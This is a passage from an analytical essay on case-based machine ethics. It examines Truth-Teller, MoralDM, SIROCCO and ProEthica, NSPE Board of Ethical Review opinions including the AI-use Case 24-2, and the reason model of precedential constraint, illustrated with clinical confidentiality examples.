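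A later experiment suggests that this omission was serious. Ashley and Keefer gave 14 high school students and six graduate students in medical ethics 12 dilemmas about disclosing information. In one, a doctor thinks that an elderly patient needs a longer rest from her demanding family than the three days in hospital that Medicare will pay for, and must decide whether to report a more serious condition than she has. One graduate student replied that he should misreport her condition only if he had no other way to give her adequate care, and suggested first trying a hospital fund, a nursing home or a different but correct diagnosis.

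This student began with the doctor's obligation to his patient and then asked under what conditions it would require a false report. Ashley and Keefer found reasoning from such role-specific obligations in 68% of the 63 responses from graduate students and 28% of the 149 from high school students. Nearly 40% of the graduate responses and about 3% of the high school responses reached the most complex level of this strategy, which required a student to imagine conditions that would justify a different action or explain why one of the options was unacceptable.

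Ashley and Keefer had expected the graduate students to compare cases explicitly, as casuists recommend, and had chosen dilemmas that invited such comparisons, but the students made relatively few. The results are preliminary, the group was small, and nobody had yet checked whether different coders would classify the answers the same way. Still, they suggest that Truth-Teller automated explicit comparison, which experienced people seldom do, and left out something they often do.

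### Structural analogy in MoralDM

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) had a different aim for MoralDM. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, they wanted to reproduce the choices that people make in psychology experiments. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the participants' responses, whether or not those responses were wise.

In one of their scenarios, a food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the original camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it. Dehghani and colleagues explain such choices by "sacred values", which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. Here the sacred value is not causing anyone's death.

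MoralDM compares the convoy case with cases it has already solved, using the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that implements the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that analogies depend on shared relations more than on surface resemblance. A description contains things, such as camps and trucks, and relations between them, such as a convoy going to a camp. It also contains relations between whole statements, such as an order to divert the convoy *causing* people to die. The engine searches for a consistent way to pair the elements of two descriptions, and favors pairings that preserve large connected systems of relations.

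In a case that MoralDM had already solved, a road safety programme saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving the money elsewhere would save 200 lives, but the 50 would be lost. Road safety has little to do with famine, but moving the money corresponds to diverting the convoy, since both actions save a larger group and cause deaths in a smaller one. The solved case includes a decision to do nothing. The convoy case has no decision yet, so the engine proposes the corresponding one, which is that the convoy should stay on its route.

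MoralDM accepts this inference only if the two cases are similar enough overall and the outcomes stand in the same relation to each other. For the convoy, it values diversion at 900, which is the 1,000 people saved minus the 100 who die, and inaction at −900. It treats two values A and B as close if

|A − B| ≤ k · max(|A|, |B|)

where a higher k makes it less sensitive to numbers. As a sacred value is at stake, it raises k from 0 to 1 and classes the outcomes as close. The published arithmetic does not actually give this result, because the values are 1,800 apart and the limit is 900. The intention is clear, though: the numbers should matter less when an action violates a sacred value.

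The program compares a new dilemma with every solved one and adopts the choice supported by the most analogies. At the same time, a separate module applies general rules about sacred values and consequences. If the two methods give different answers, the program uses the module's.

MoralDM gave the same answers as the participants on all eight scenarios in one test and on 11 of 12 in another. In the larger test, the rules alone gave 8 correct answers and analogy alone gave 11. For example, the rules failed on a scenario about Israeli settlements because no rule identified land as a sacred value for Israelis. Analogy gave the correct answer on three of the four scenarios the rules got wrong, in part by drawing on a case about a nature reserve. A companion paper, *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues 2008), reports agreement on 15 of 16 scenarios, but 12 of the 16 are from the larger test.

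The score of 11 out of 12 is less impressive than it looks. Blass and Forbus, who extended the program, note in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015) that the right answer in most of the available dilemmas was to do nothing. They avoided those dilemmas in their own tests because a program could do well on them by chance. If doing nothing was the right answer in all 12 scenarios, as it seems to have been, a program that always recommended it would have outscored MoralDM.

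Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether the program improved with experience. They built 254 case libraries from the eight solved scenarios and used each one to test the program's analogies on the scenarios it left out. With more cases, the program answered more scenarios correctly and left fewer unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

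### Remembering cases or generalising from them

Surface resemblance can explain such errors. Suppose a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one scenario, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one person. In another, you can throw another guest onto the bomb, killing that guest but saving the nine. Most people in the original experiment accepted throwing the bomb but not throwing the guest. Blass and Forbus explain the difference by the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids using harm as the means. A program that matches cases by features such as the restaurant, the bomb and the nine guests will pick each scenario as the closest precedent for the other and reach the wrong judgement in both.

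MoralDM compared every new dilemma with every case it had already solved. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that this would become unmanageable as the number of cases grew. Blass and Forbus therefore added a quick initial search that picks out up to three promising cases by their overall content, and only those go through the full structural comparison.

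A program can also merge similar solved cases into a generalisation, which records how often each fact occurs in those cases. The program ignores facts that are too rare. If a bomb occurs in one case and a runaway trolley in another, neither counts for much, but the generalisation keeps the pattern the cases share, such as an action that kills one person as a side effect of saving several.

Blass and Forbus tested the program on eight scenarios that were easy to confuse. The scenarios formed four pairs like the two restaurant cases, so each had three others with the same moral structure and four with the opposite one. The program tried to solve each scenario after learning from every possible selection of the other seven.

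Using generalisations alone, the program did exactly as well as when it compared each problem with every stored case, and both methods were fully accurate once it had all seven other cases. Using individual cases alone, it reached nearly 100% accuracy with four stored cases but fell to 75% with seven. In supplementary notes, Blass and Forbus attribute the drop to how the program searched its memory. It searched at most twice for each problem, and a search often returned fewer than three cases. With seven cases stored, both searches could return only misleading ones, leaving the program without a good match. They expect accuracy to rise steadily with a much larger library.

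The test was easier than these figures suggest. The program rejected any analogy that contradicted the information it already had, so it either found the right answer or found none. People had also supplied much of the moral analysis. Each solved case came with its correct decision and a justification. The justification for throwing the bomb included the facts that the action prevents a bad outcome and that the harm is not the means of preventing it. The program used hand-written rules to work out the same kinds of facts about each new scenario.

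Blass and Forbus say that the program followed the doctrine of double effect without being given it explicitly. Nobody wrote the doctrine down as a rule, but the program already had a label for the distinction on which the doctrine depends, and needed only to learn which value of that label went with which verdict. Blass and Forbus describe their results as preliminary because all eight scenarios concern double effect.

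### How the programs meet the five requirements

Truth-Teller does not start from settled cases, since Victor's and Terry's stories both end in a question and the program stores no answer to either. McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, fairly describes it as implementing "aspects" of casuistry. MoralDM does use solved cases, but their solutions rest on the majority view of participants in an experiment, which is a much weaker basis than the agreement among doctors about brain death. Its original version also lets general rules overrule analogies, which is the top-down method that Winkler rejected. Blass and Forbus use analogy to make the decision, although they still use rules to prepare the cases.

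Both designs allow the weight of a feature to vary. Fairness matters more in Truth-Teller when people trust each other, and numbers matter less in MoralDM when someone's action would violate a sacred value. In Blass and Forbus's version, a death can count decisively against one action and not against another, depending on the death's causal role. This is closer to what contextualists want than fixed weights would be, but people wrote the rules for these variations in advance. In Truth-Teller, for example, altruism can only make a reason stronger. A patient whose doctor lied to spare her distress might think the kindness made the lie more patronising, but the program cannot represent her objection.

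Truth-Teller is much better than MoralDM at giving reasons that others can contest. Victor could reply that his client, an experienced businesswoman, relies on him less than the program assumes. A critic can also inspect MoralDM's analogies, and could deny that moving money is like diverting a convoy. But MoralDM was built to predict a choice, not to persuade anyone, and the number of analogies favouring a choice is not itself a moral reason for it.

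Neither program can detect a morally relevant feature that nobody has labelled. In Truth-Teller, people wrote the descriptions, the list of relationships and the hierarchy of reasons. They had already decided that Terry's influence on children was a reason for honesty, so the program only had to find that Victor had no similar reason. According to *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a later version of McLaren's article, any ethical theory is difficult to make computational without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. Contextualists would add that choosing the description is often the hardest part of the moral problem.

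MoralDM's language system eliminated only some of this work. It could read only simplified English, and experimenters had to choose between the interpretations it offered. Dehghani and colleagues hand-encoded 8 of the 12 scenarios in their larger test. Blass and Forbus had to add the fact that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers on the bus die. *Neural Analogical Matching* (2020) used 420 comparisons from the MoralDM research to test a neural network trained on synthetic data to match structures. The network replaced the hand-built matching procedure but still needed formal descriptions of the cases.

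Neither program can properly revise a settled case. Truth-Teller has no verdicts to revise, and MoralDM has no procedure for deciding that a stored verdict was wrong. Generalisation does reduce the influence of an unusual case as ordinary ones accumulate, which helps if the unusual case was a mistake. But if it was the only case that people had judged correctly, the correct judgement will gradually lose its influence.

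## How programs find precedents in engineering ethics

Truth-Teller had no verdicts to draw on, and MoralDM took its verdicts from psychology experiments. Engineering ethics has a better source of verdicts. The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, has published opinions since 1958. In each opinion, the board states the facts of a problem, applies the society's code of ethics and reaches a conclusion, often drawing on its earlier opinions.

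Two systems search this archive for material relevant to a new problem. Bruce McLaren, who had worked on Truth-Teller, developed SIROCCO with Kevin Ashley in the late 1990s and relied on people to encode the cases. ProEthica, developed by Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber of Drexel University, uses large language models for most of the encoding.

### The board and its opinions

NSPE set up the board in 1954 because engineers and local societies kept asking how the code applied to specific circumstances. Ingraham and Siegel (2019), in *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path*, report that the first published case concerned questionable actions on a hydroelectric project financed by the World Bank. By 2019 there were 636 cases, and NSPE now counts more than 650. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, who are all licensed engineers. They do not rule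 on actual violations. Some of their cases are based on situations NSPE members have submitted, and others are hypothetical.

The board published 12 new cases in 2019. For each, one member read the facts aloud and the group talked until it agreed. One board member told Ingraham and Siegel that this sometimes took 25 minutes and occasionally more than 90.

Toulmin's commissioners also found it easy to agree on one case at a time, but the board has the added advantage of a shared profession and a written code. Engineers who aren't on the board can be harder to satisfy. In 2015, Daryl Armentrout won the society's ethics essay contest with an answer to a conflict-of-interest case, in which an engineer served on a county development agency and co-owned a firm that the county was considering hiring. Several other NSPE members rebutted his answer.

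### An engineer, a client and an AI tool

A recent NSPE opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), shows how the board uses precedents. An environmental engineer has to prepare a client's report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant and plans for modifying the groundwater infrastructure at a site. The engineer is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to check the drafts has retired. So the engineer enters the client's information into AI software that is new to the market and unfamiliar to the engineer.

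The engineer checks the resulting report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review. Neither document mentions the AI. The client finds the report satisfactory, although it reads as if two people had written it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

The board considered the report first, starting from Case 90-6, in which it had allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-assisted drafting software, provided that they had prepared the documents themselves or directed the people who did. (Licensed engineers use a seal to take professional responsibility for a document.) The board thought that the thorough check had kept the report under the engineer's direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. But it faulted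 the engineer for not citing technical sources and for uploading the client's information without permission, which it considered "tantamount to placing the Client's private information in the public domain."

The point about the upload is doubtful. The board calls the software open-source, but that term refers to who may inspect and modify a program, not where users' data go. An engineer could run an open-source program on an office computer without the data leaving the building. Anyone who relies on Case 24-2 as a precedent about confidentiality should first find out where the data went.

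For the plans, the board turned to Case 98-3. An engineer in that case had bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, and had then offered design services without any experience in the field. The board distinguished this precedent because the engineer in Case 24-2 was experienced and "not incompetent", but it kept the principle that technology must never replace engineering judgement. Using AI for the plans was acceptable, but by handing them over after a cursory look, the engineer in Case 24-2 had failed to maintain "responsible charge", which means active involvement in the work from conception to completion.

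The method resembles casuistry. Case 90-6 is a clear example of acceptable software use, and Case 98-3, which involved a CD-ROM, is a clear example of unacceptable use. The AI-written report is fairly close to Case 90-6, apart from its two faults, and the plans are closer to Case 98-3.

The board was less clear about whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI. It cited Case 83-3 for the rule that engineers must acknowledge significant contributions by others. In its discussion, it wrote that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under section III.9 of the code, which requires engineers to give credit where credit is due. Yet in its conclusion, it found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract required it, and advised engineers to consider doing so. The board may have used "warranting" to mean only that disclosure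 would have been a good idea, but section III.9 imposes a duty, and a later reader could cite the opinion for either view.

### Principles defined by their cases

Section III.9 also shows why a program cannot simply apply the code. The section requires credit for "those to whom credit is due" but gives no conditions for identifying them. Legal philosophers call such language open-textured because it is clear enough in ordinary cases, but nobody can settle in advance how it applies to every new one. McLaren gives this as a reason why the usual tools of logic are unsuitable for ethical reasoning. A program can deduce little from a principle if it cannot tell whether the principle applies.

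In some fields, it is nearly impossible to write an intensional definition of a principle, which would state the conditions under which the principle applies. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, studied hundreds of professional ethics opinions to see how decision-makers cope with this difficulty. They suggested that ethics boards were instead defining principles extensionally, gradually giving each one meaning through the facts and cases to which they applied it.

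NSPE's own catalogue works in much the same way. Under section III.9, NSPE lists opinions about claiming credit for a former employer's work, a possible patent infringement in a foreign country, and material on the website of an engineer's new firm. The list now includes Case 24-2. The society's ethics reference guide also includes an index of cases alongside the code (NSPE, 2021).

A new opinion can extend a principle to cases that its wording did not suggest. Someone reading section III.9 before Case 24-2 would probably have thought of colleagues and former employers, not software. The board applied the section to both the missing technical citations and the AI's contribution, but did not go on to require disclosure of the AI.

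This partly resembles Winkler's idea that people should work towards principles by comparing cases, but the board had a written code from the start, and the wording of that code still limits what board members can plausibly decide. A list of past cases cannot by itself show how to decide new ones. If an engineer should acknowledge an AI system that drafted a report, the list does not settle whether the engineer should also acknowledge a spelling checker. The board's explanation does help, because it rests on how much the AI had shaped the work, and a spelling checker usually contributes very little. A program that uses extensional definitions therefore has to store some of the board's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

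### How SIROCCO searched the archive

People had to translate a case into a special notation before SIROCCO could use it. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes this notation as limited but expressive. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) calls it the Ethics Transcription Language. Because two people might encode the same story differently, the developers built a web tool to help keep the descriptions consistent.

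The notation turns a story into a series of simple events, each with its participants and its place in time. The board decided Case 24-2 long after the developers had built SIROCCO, but a simplified version of part of it might look like this:

1. The client hires the engineer to design modifications to the site.
2. After 1, the engineer enters the client's information into a design program.
3. After 2, the design program produces plans.
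4. After 3, the engineer briefly reviews the plans.
5. After 4, the engineer submits the plans to the client.

The order of events can matter morally. If the client agreed to share the information before the engineer uploaded it, the engineer did nothing wrong in that respect. If the client agreed only afterwards, the engineer had already broken a confidence, even if the client did not mind. A program that recorded only "information uploaded" and "client agreed" could not distinguish these situations.

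SIROCCO's stored cases used an extended version of the notation, which also recorded how the board had applied the code. For Case 24-2, an encoder could connect the confidentiality rule to event 2, and the rule on direction and control to events 4 and 5. These connections put the extensional definitions into a form that a computer can search.

SIROCCO searched in two stages. It first looked for stored cases with similar kinds of events, without checking whether the events fitted together in the same way. It then tried to map the events of the most promising cases onto those of the new case, taking account of who did what and when. Blass and Forbus later added a similar quick first search to MoralDM.

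Suppose a structural engineer used a new program to design a footbridge and submitted the drawings after a quick look. The first stage might find Cases 90-6, 98-3 and 24-2, because all three involve design software. In the second stage, Case 24-2 should match best, because it also has a brief review between the software's output and the submission. SIROCCO could then suggest the rule on direction and control, with Case 24-2 as an example of how the board had applied it.

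*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that SIROCCO suggests information that could help the user make a decision, but avoids moral judgements. The footbridge engineer would still have to work out whether the precedent applied. This limit is sensible because a relevant precedent may not have the right answer for the new case. The board found Case 98-3 useful partly because it differed from the board's own case.

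McLaren and Ashley tested SIROCCO against other retrieval methods, including full-text search. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately than the methods that lacked information about how the board had applied its principles. This supports their hypothesis, since the links between facts and principles would not have improved the predictions if the board's explanations had no bearing on its decisions.

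The result is less informative about how SIROCCO would compare with modern search. Full-text systems at the time depended mostly on matching words, so a search for "drawings" could miss an opinion about "plans". SIROCCO also needed far more human work. Before the search began, somebody had to encode every stored case and the user's own problem, and decide which events to include.

### Nine components in ProEthica

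ProEthica's developers wanted to keep a structured description of each case without having people write it from scratch. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, proposed combining language models with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and their relations. The definitions are supposed to stop a model from inventing content or describing the same thing differently each time. Like SIROCCO, ProEthica is meant to assist professionals rather than replace their judgement.

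Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, divide a case into nine components. Roles come first, because in their framework a professional role generates abstract principles, and the principles specify concrete obligations. States and resources describe the situation and the knowledge available in it. Events prompt people to take actions, while capabilities and constraints limit what they can or may do. The language model works through the text in three passes, and a person reviews the results of each. Rauch and Weber use Case 24-2 as their example:

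| Pass | Component | Items found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| 1 | States | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| 1 | Resources | 29 | Section II.1.a of the NSPE code |
| 2 | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| 2 | Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| 2 | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| 2 | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
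| 3 | Events | 3 | Client requests AI design |
| 3 | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

The third pass also links these items by time and cause. The system then looks for conflicts, such as that between delivering the plans on time and checking them properly. It found five things the engineer could have done instead, including hiring a specialist and declining the project.

Some of the items are hard to reconcile with the opinion. The client never requested an AI design; using AI was the engineer's own idea. The board did not cite Section II.1.a. ProEthica also labels the case a violation of the boundary of AI competence, whereas the board said the engineer was competent but had failed to supervise the work.

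Rauch and Weber could defend the label by arguing that the engineer had no experience with the software. But the label makes Case 24-2 look more like the CD-ROM case on the very point where the board thought the two differed. The problem remained even though a person had reviewed the extraction and approved the classification.

Even so, ProEthica goes further than earlier programs towards detecting features that nobody has labelled. A user can give it ordinary prose, and the model can propose new classes of item for the reviewer to accept. SIROCCO could not use a fact that the encoder had left out. ProEthica may extract such a fact from the text, although it still has to fit the fact into one of nine components.

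### Testing ProEthica

To search for precedents, ProEthica converts the items in each component into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) explains that the system embeds the components independently so that users can trace a similarity score to the items that produced it. They could, for example, look for cases with similar roles but different actions. This is more useful than a single score for the whole case to someone who wants to contest a comparison.

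Rauch and Weber tested the search on 119 cases. The correct answers were the precedents that the board had cited. Their structured methods found these precedents at 3 to 8 times the random baseline and did better than a method that embedded whole sections of the text.

The practical value of a multiple like this depends on how many cases the program returns. Suppose it returns 10 of the other 118 cases. If it chose them at random, it would find any particular precedent with a probability of 10/118, or about 8.5%. Three times that is 25%, and eight times is 68%. If it returns only five cases, the same multiples give about 13% and 34%. An engineer would be fairly happy with 68%, but at 13% would miss most of the precedents the board considered relevant. The comparison with section embeddings is more informative than the one with random choice, because somebody might realistically use embeddings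 instead.

The test may also be easier than real use, because a published opinion includes the board's analysis, whereas an engineer with a new problem has only the facts. In Case 24-2, the analysis describes the CD-ROM case at length. ProEthica's extraction includes an obligation to verify AI-generated designs, which also comes from the analysis rather than the statement of facts. A system that reads the whole opinion therefore gets strong hints about which precedents to look for. A system that embeds sections of text also gets them if those sections include the discussion. That makes the comparison between the two systems fairer, but it does not show how either would do on a new problem. A stricter test would give both systems only the facts.

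*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) also reports a study in which evaluators trained in engineering judged each of the five linked views in ProEthica's case analyses helpful. This is encouraging for a tool meant to support discussion. But people can find an analysis helpful even if it contains mistakes, especially if it is well organised and they have no reason to check it against the original. It would be more useful to know whether an ethics committee notices more of the relevant considerations with ProEthica than without it.

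### Agreeing with the board

A program that recovers the board's citations has matched the board's choices, but it may not have found all the relevant cases. The board may not know about a useful precedent, or may leave it out because two others make the same point. If ProEthica finds that precedent, the test counts it as an error.

The citations can also contain mistakes. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), the society's magazine reprint of the opinion on AI, cites Case 98-3 as the precedent for acknowledging other people's contributions, but the version in the case database cites Case 83-3. The magazine is probably wrong, since Case 98-3 is about the CD-ROM. A program graded against the magazine's citations would lose marks for retrieving Case 83-3.

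Agreement with the board is weaker still as evidence of moral correctness. NSPE's code used to prohibit engineers from competing for work on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the ban violated antitrust law. A program that perfectly predicted the board's citations in the 1960s would have helped to enforce the ban, and its score would have been perfect whether or not the ban was justified.

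Agreement is still useful because engineers need to know what their profession expects of them, even if they disagree with it. The philosopher Michael Davis, who uses the opinions in teaching, told Ingraham and Siegel that the opinions prove engineering ethics to be "in some sense, objective". They do show that an engineer's duties are more than personal taste, because anyone can look up how the board has interpreted them. But a public, consistently applied standard can still be a bad one, and whether the board's past decisions should bind anyone is a separate question.

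### What the archive leaves out

Many ethical problems never reach NSPE's board, because its cases begin with a question from a member or with a hypothetical situation. An engineer who has falsified a safety test is unlikely to ask the board about it, and a resident with a contaminated well has probably never heard of the board. Disciplinary cases begin when somebody complains about an engineer. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) examines 387 disciplinary cases against engineers in Quebec from 2010 to 2024 and argues that students need to see real examples of misconduct.

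Disciplinary records are selective too, because someone has to notice the misconduct and report it, but their gaps differ from those in the board's opinions. A program that searches only the opinions will probably find more about honest uncertainty than about deliberate wrongdoing, and its users should not take the number of precedents on a topic as a sign of how often the problem occurs.

The published facts also contain much less detail than a real situation. In Case 24-2, they omit whether anyone drinks the groundwater, whether the client had set a tight deadline, and whether another engineer could have taken over the mentor's reviews. They mention a seal on the draft report but not on the plans, although the board's conclusion assumes that the engineer sealed both. Anyone encoding the case has to decide whether to include the sealing of the plans.

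Short descriptions work well for teaching, since they let students concentrate on the point at issue. They are less suitable for a program meant to detect unexpected features, because someone has already removed most of the facts that seemed unimportant. Language models cannot recover those facts from the text that remains. A program that compares a detailed new problem with these summaries may also give too little weight to a fact because no earlier opinion mentions anything like it.

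NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed since then. Andrew Katz, an engineering education researcher, analysed 620 of the board's cases and found that their topics, language and conclusions had changed over time, as had the board's interpretation of the code. If a principle gets its meaning from the cases where the board has applied it, some of those cases will be out of date. A program that keeps every case will include applications that the profession has since rejected, but dropping everything before 1980 would also remove good precedents.

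Recording each opinion's date and the code's wording at the time would help with the obvious changes, but not when the board has changed its mind without changing the code, or ought to change its mind and has not. Contextualists want a reasoner that can revise settled cases, but SIROCCO and ProEthica retrieve what the board decided and leave any revision to people.

Finally, the board's job is to interpret a professional code, and people also have moral duties that do not come from their profession. The code puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but all seven members of the board are engineers. In 2019, four were in private practice, two were professors and one worked in government. Clients and members of the public appear in the cases but have no part in deciding them.

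ProEthica builds this perspective into its descriptions by deriving principles from professional roles. This works well for deciding how carefully an engineer must check a set of plans, but less well for deciding whether she should accept a job designing a weapons factory. The code requires her to be competent and honest, and to protect the people who will work in the building. To decide whether to help build it at all, she would need to compare her situation with cases from outside engineering, and neither program has any.

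## How a decided case constrains a new one

SIROCCO and ProEthica find precedents but leave users to work out what follows from them. The philosopher John Horty developed an exact test, known as the reason model, for whether a precedent settles a new case or only offers a comparison. He worked on it further with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon. They designed it for courts, but it can represent any choice between two outcomes, such as a clinician's choice to keep or reveal a patient's secret.

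### The reason model

Suppose that a patient has a serious infection and his partner does not know. After some hesitation, the clinician warns the partner. Four factors bear on the decision, two in favour of disclosure (d) and two in favour of keeping the secret (k):

- d1: The partner is at serious risk.
- d2: The patient refuses to warn the partner.
- k1: The clinician promised to keep the diagnosis secret.
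- k2: The patient is likely to face stigma if people find out.

Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, notes that factors like these are often all that lawyers have when there are no clear rules. The reason model assumes that each factor always favours the same side.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, states the model compactly. A reason is a set of factors that all favour one side, so {k1} and {k1, k2} are both reasons for secrecy. A rule, written U → s, means that reason U supports outcome s. Rules are defeasible, which means that they hold by default and can lose to a stronger reason on the other side. A case consists of the facts X, the rule r on which the decision rested, and the outcome s. If the clinician warned the partner because of d1 and d2, the case is

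c = ⟨{d1, d2, k1, k2}, {d1, d2} → disclose, disclose⟩

Every decision ranks some reasons above others. If U is a reason for the side that lost and V is a reason for the side that won, then

U <c V if and only if U ⊆ X and premise(r) ⊆ V

Here ⊆ means "is contained in", and premise(r) is the reason in the rule, {d1, d2}. Under the clinician's decision, {k1, k2} therefore ranks below {d1, d2}. So does {k1}, because if the promise and the stigma together were not enough to justify secrecy, the promise alone would not be enough. Both also rank below any larger reason that includes d1 and d2.

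A case base contains all the rankings that its cases create. It is inconsistent if two of its cases rank the same pair of reasons in opposite orders. A new decision is permissible if adding it to a consistent case base leaves the case base consistent. If every permissible decision has the same outcome, the precedents force that outcome.

### The next patient

Suppose a second patient's case has d1, d2 and k1, but no likely stigma. To keep this patient's secret, the clinician would have to rely on the promise, using the rule {k1} → keep secret. That decision would rank {d1, d2} below {k1}, but the precedent ranks them the other way round. Keeping the secret would therefore make the case base inconsistent, so the clinician must warn the partner. This is a fortiori reasoning, because the argument for disclosure is at least as strong as it was in the first case.

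A third patient was also promised secrecy, has a partner at risk and is unlikely to face stigma, but says he will abandon treatment if the clinician tells anyone (k3). If the clinician keeps quiet and gives only the promise as the reason, the decision conflicts with the precedent as before. If the reason is {k3} or {k1, k3}, there is no conflict, because the precedent ranks only the reasons for secrecy present in the first case, which did not include k3. The clinician may therefore decide either way, but can justify secrecy only by citing k3.

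The choice between {k3} and {k1, k3} as the reason for a decision affects later cases. Suppose a fourth patient threatens to abandon treatment, but nobody promised him anything. If the clinician kept the third patient's secret because of k3 alone, that decision requires secrecy for the fourth patient. If the reason was {k1, k3}, the clinician is still free to disclose, because the decision showed only that the threat and the promise together were enough. A cautious decision-maker can therefore limit a decision's influence by including more factors in the reason. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, make the same point about a court that adds factors to its rule.

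The model also leaves open cases that combine factors in untested ways. Suppose one precedent shows that a promise and likely stigma do not justify secrecy, and another shows that a threat to abandon treatment does not justify it either. A clinician who faces both a promise and a threat may still decide that together they are enough. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond, whose work inspired the reason model, suggested that each precedent comes with a growing list of facts that courts have found insufficient to defeat it. Horty and Bench-Capon object that such a list covers only single factors. It would include the promise, the stigma and the threat, but would not show that the promise and the threat had yet to be considered together. Contextualists should welcome this correction, since they expect features to matter differently in combination.

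### Precedents as rules

On a simpler view, a precedent lays down a rule that later decision-makers must apply. The first clinician's decision would then require clinicians to disclose whenever a third party is at serious risk and the patient refuses to warn them. Horty and Bench-Capon call this the strict rule model and attribute it to the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who prefers it. Their own model keeps the rules but makes them defeasible.

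The difference appears when the new case contains something that was missing from the old one:

| Factors in the new case | Reason model | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| d1, d2, k1 | Disclose | Disclose |
| d1, d2, k1, k3 | Either outcome, but secrecy must rest partly on k3 | Disclose |
| d1, k1 | Either outcome | The rule does not apply |

The five factors can combine in 21 ways that include at least one factor on each side. The strict rule settles seven of these and the reason model settles three. The strict rule is therefore more useful to a patient who wants to know, before confiding in a clinician, whether his secret is safe. But it treats the first clinician's decision as also covering threats to abandon treatment, which that clinician never had to consider. Contextualists want people to consider such facts when they come up, so the reason model suits them better.

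An even simpler view, the result model, ignores the decision-maker's reason. As van Woerkom explains in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, it requires only that if an earlier case went one party's way, any new case at least as favourable to that party must go the same way. For the first clinician's decision, the two models give the same result, because the stated reason included every factor in favour of disclosure. They would differ if the clinician had given only d1 as the reason. The reason model would then require disclosure even when the patient was willing to warn his partner, since the clinician had treated the risk as sufficient on its own. The result model would not, because a case without a refusal is less favourable to disclosure than the first.

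The stated reason is therefore very important, but it can be hard to find. Horty and Bench-Capon assume that each case has one plain rule, but they acknowledge that judges rarely state such a rule and may reach the same decision for different reasons. Ethics committees have the same trouble. Toulmin's commissioners agreed on their recommendations but disagreed about the principles behind them. They might still have agreed on which *factors* mattered, which is all the reason model needs. If they had not, the result model would have been the safer choice, although it would have made less use of what each commissioner thought.

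All of these models give little guidance on the hardest cases. The man on the ventilator is alive and has wishes, and both are new factors in favour of continuing treatment, so the precedent of the brain-dead patient does not force a decision. Most moral problems that reach a committee probably have some such new factor, because otherwise nobody would have needed to ask the committee.

### A promise obtained by fraud

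The reason model handles changes in weight fairly well, because one factor can outweigh several others and any new factor can reopen a question. Its assumption that each factor always favours the same side is harder to reconcile with Dancy's holism about reasons.

Suppose a patient obtained the promise by falsely telling the clinician that his partner already knew about the infection. The clinician did make the promise, so k1 is present, but most people would think the promise no longer counts for anything. How much this matters depends on where the promise obtained by fraud occurs.

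In the second patient's case, the precedent forces disclosure even if the promise was genuine, and the reasons for disclosure are stronger if it was not.

It does more damage if the *first* patient was the one who lied. The model then records that the risk and the refusal outweighed both a promise and likely stigma, when they outweighed only the stigma. If the next clinician has made a genuine promise, the model still requires the clinician to break it, based on a precedent that involved no genuine promise. Disclosure may be the right decision, but the precedent does not establish that.

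A fraudulent promise also creates a problem when the earlier case was decided in favour of secrecy because of a promise. Suppose a patient's sister wanted to know his diagnosis so that she could help look after him (d3), and the clinician kept it secret because of a promise (k1). This decision ranks {d3} below {k1}. Another patient then lies to obtain such a promise, and his sister asks for his diagnosis for the same reason. The model requires secrecy again. Secrecy might still be right, because clinicians have a general duty of confidentiality, but the fraudulent promise cannot be the reason.

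One could record the lie as another factor in favour of disclosure. The clinician could then tell the sister, since the earlier case involved no lie, but only by giving the lie as part of the reason for telling her. This misdescribes the situation, because the patient's lie cancels the promise but gives nobody a reason to share his diagnosis. The same mistake would allow a clinician to reveal a secret just because the patient had lied to obtain the promise, even if nobody needed to know.

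### Finer descriptions and intermediate factors

Generalists have a better repair, which is to describe the factor more precisely. If k1 becomes "the clinician made the promise without being deceived", a promise obtained by fraud no longer counts as k1. This removes the error in all three situations. For example, when the first patient lied, k1 is absent from the precedent, so the next clinician's genuine promise is a new factor that leaves the decision open.

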